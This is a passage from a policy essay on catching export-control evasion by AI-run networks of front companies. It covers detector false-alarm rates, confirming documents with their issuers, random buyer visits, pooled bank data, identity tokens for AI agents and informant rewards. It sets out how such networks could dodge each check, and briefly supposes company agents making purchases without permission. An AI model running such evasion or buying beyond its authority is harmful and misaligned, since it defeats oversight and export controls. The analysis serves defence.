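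Suppose the detector flags 90% of illegal orders and 5% of honest ones. If 1% of 100,000 orders are illegal, it flags 900 illegal orders and 4,950 honest ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. But diverted spindles are probably much rarer. If one order in 10,000 is illegal, the detector flags nine illegal orders and about 5,000 honest ones, and investigators examine about 557 flagged orders for each illegal one they find. For half of the alarms to be correct at that rate, the detector could flag only about one honest order in 11,000.

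Investigators can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer accounts. When the payment operator in Project Hertha flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the alarms were false. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the criminal ones, 73% of the alarms were false. A short list is therefore reliable but misses most criminal accounts, and a careful network can escape detection by keeping its accounts off the list.

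A second check that errs for different reasons helps more. Suppose the spindle maker phones the stated end user in each of the 5,009 flagged orders. If the calls expose eight of the nine illegal orders and raise doubts about 1% of the honest ones, investigators have 58 orders left to examine, about seven for each illegal one. These rates are invented, but they show why an unreliable alarm can still be useful for choosing which orders to ask about.

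### Asking the issuer

Arnold recommends that banks use AI to search trade documents for contradictions, such as a shipment of textiles that weighs as much as heavy machinery. This method works only if the person or software producing the documents makes a mistake. Asking the supposed issuer whether a document is genuine can expose even a forgery with no mistakes. For example, a chamber of commerce can say that it never issued a certificate, however well the certificate is formatted.

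The call that exposed Harbour Tools was a check of this kind. The caller has to find the issuer's phone number independently, because the one on a false document may lead back to the network. An honest buyer loses little time if the issuer answers the same day, but a company registry abroad may take weeks or never reply. Digital signatures could make the check almost instant, though thousands of registries, banks and trade bodies would first have to adopt them.

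Confirmation shows who issued a document, but not whether its contents are true. The North Korean coal papers carried authentic stamps, and a front company's registration is usually genuine. If suppliers confirmed documents routinely, networks would have more reason to rely on real companies and on officials who issue papers without checking them. That is slower and more expensive than forgery, and it brings in people who could later become witnesses. Involving more people would also weaken an AI-run network's main advantage, which is that it needs few of them.

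### Visiting the buyer

A visit can test whether the contents are true. The visitor can check that the repair shop exists, that it has presses that could use such a spindle and, after delivery, that the part with the right serial number is there. This can expose a network that has made no mistake, because to pass the check it has to stage convincing evidence in a real building, as the defendants in the server case allegedly did with their dummy machines.

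Visits are expensive, and a manufacturer with thousands of customers cannot visit them all. Honest buyers may also resent showing their workshops to a supplier who sells to their competitors. Choosing buyers at random would spread the burden and make the visits harder to predict. If a manufacturer visits 5% of its buyers this way, a network that places one order has a 5% chance of a visit, but one that orders through 20 front companies has about a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^20).

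Random visits thus make it harder to operate at the scale that Arnold fears, because a network that cheaply registers 20 companies with software would still need 20 convincing workshops, which are expensive. The network could respond by placing fewer orders, buying from sellers that make no visits, or finding a genuine factory that would pass the spindle on. Visits would therefore work best for parts that only a few manufacturers make, if all of those manufacturers adopted the policy. They would also need to visit after delivery to catch a factory that resold the spindle.

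### Pooling bank data

If the three front companies that bought the spindle, the bearings and the controller used different banks, those banks would have to combine their records to see that the workshop had paid for everything. Arnold notes that a bank in Singapore cannot currently train its model on the transactions of a bank in London. He proposes a protected "National Security Data Enclave" in which banks could pool cross-border transactions, without customers' names, solely to train models to detect this kind of trade.

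The obstacles are mostly legal and practical. In an earlier project, Aurora, the BIS Innovation Hub found regulatory, data-protection, technical and operational problems and concluded that such schemes needed real-world trials. Honest customers would lose some privacy even if codes replaced names in the pooled data, because a detailed pattern of payments can identify a business. They might also suffer more from false alarms, since a warning that would previously have affected one account could reach every bank in the scheme.

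In Project Hertha, sharing data helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks, and much less with schemes that used few accounts and a mixture of payment methods. Pooled data might therefore encourage networks to stay small. Pooling might make little difference to a network buying a single spindle, but one that used AI to run hundreds of front companies would lose some of the benefit of doing so.

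### Identifying AI agents

Arnold also suggests a "know-your-API" standard for AI agents that use a bank's API, the interface through which other programs exchange data with it. Each agent would have to carry a digital token linked to a person with a verified identity. An agent without a token could not get in, so the bank would not need to catch it making a mistake.

The token would lead investigators to a person, but perhaps to the wrong one. A network could use a stolen identity or pay someone to lend their name, as it already does for company directors. If the same person vouched for agents at five companies, the token would be a new identifier shared by all five. An agent might also avoid the rule by using a web page meant for ordinary customers. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that telling agents from people by their technical traces would be "futile", because both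 increasingly use the same devices and channels.

Such a standard would be more useful inside a company whose agents might buy things without permission. Each order could carry the agent's token and the responsible manager's name, so an accountant who saw an unexplained spindle would know whom to ask. Honest firms would have to register their agents and keep the records current, a modest burden for a large company but heavier for a small shop.

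Two of Arnold's other proposals would add checks where agents need outside services. Cloud companies would verify customers who rent enough computing power to run networks of agents, and payment systems would freeze suspiciously fast chains of transfers, such as one through ten countries in ten seconds, until a person had reviewed them. A network with its own computers would escape the first check. The second would catch only networks that move money quickly, and someone buying a machine part can usually wait a few days.

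### Paying outsiders for tips

Rewards for outsiders such as the forwarder's clerk do not depend on anyone in the network defecting, but they work only if the outsider has seen enough to be suspicious. A US bill tracked in Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would require the Commerce Department to pay for information about export-control violations, including those that do not involve chips. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026. According to FastDemocracy, a House committee had approved a companion bill in April by 43 votes to 1.

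In June, Kean (2026), the sponsor of the House bill, proposed adding the text to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version in July, while the Senate's remained stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). It is unclear whether the House accepted Kean's addition, and the rewards do not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

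Under the House bill, as PolicyRisk summarizes it, informants would receive 10% to 30% of a fine, as they do from the SEC, provided the government collected more than $1 million. People who are not American citizens could apply, so a clerk in the port city would be eligible. The Senate bill would create a secure website for reports and protect informants' confidentiality, according to one of its sponsors (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Fines would pay for the programme. Supporters at the think tank IAPS point out in *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* that the SEC programme on which this one is modelled has helped to produce more than $6 billion in penalties.

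A clerk whose tip led to a $2 million fine could receive between $200,000 and $600,000, but only if the fine was collected. A front company abroad may have no money that American officials can reach, and an order for one spindle may never lead to a fine that large. The clerk could help stop a shipment to a missile workshop and receive nothing. The programme would work better against careless or dishonest American sellers, which have assets to lose and staff who can see the accounts.

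A smaller payment for any tip that stopped an illegal shipment would suit the clerk better, and he would not have to wait years for a fine. It would also attract more mistaken and malicious reports, including some from competitors of honest firms. The Commerce Department could limit the damage by paying only for tips it had confirmed, for example by calling the stated end user or opening the crate.
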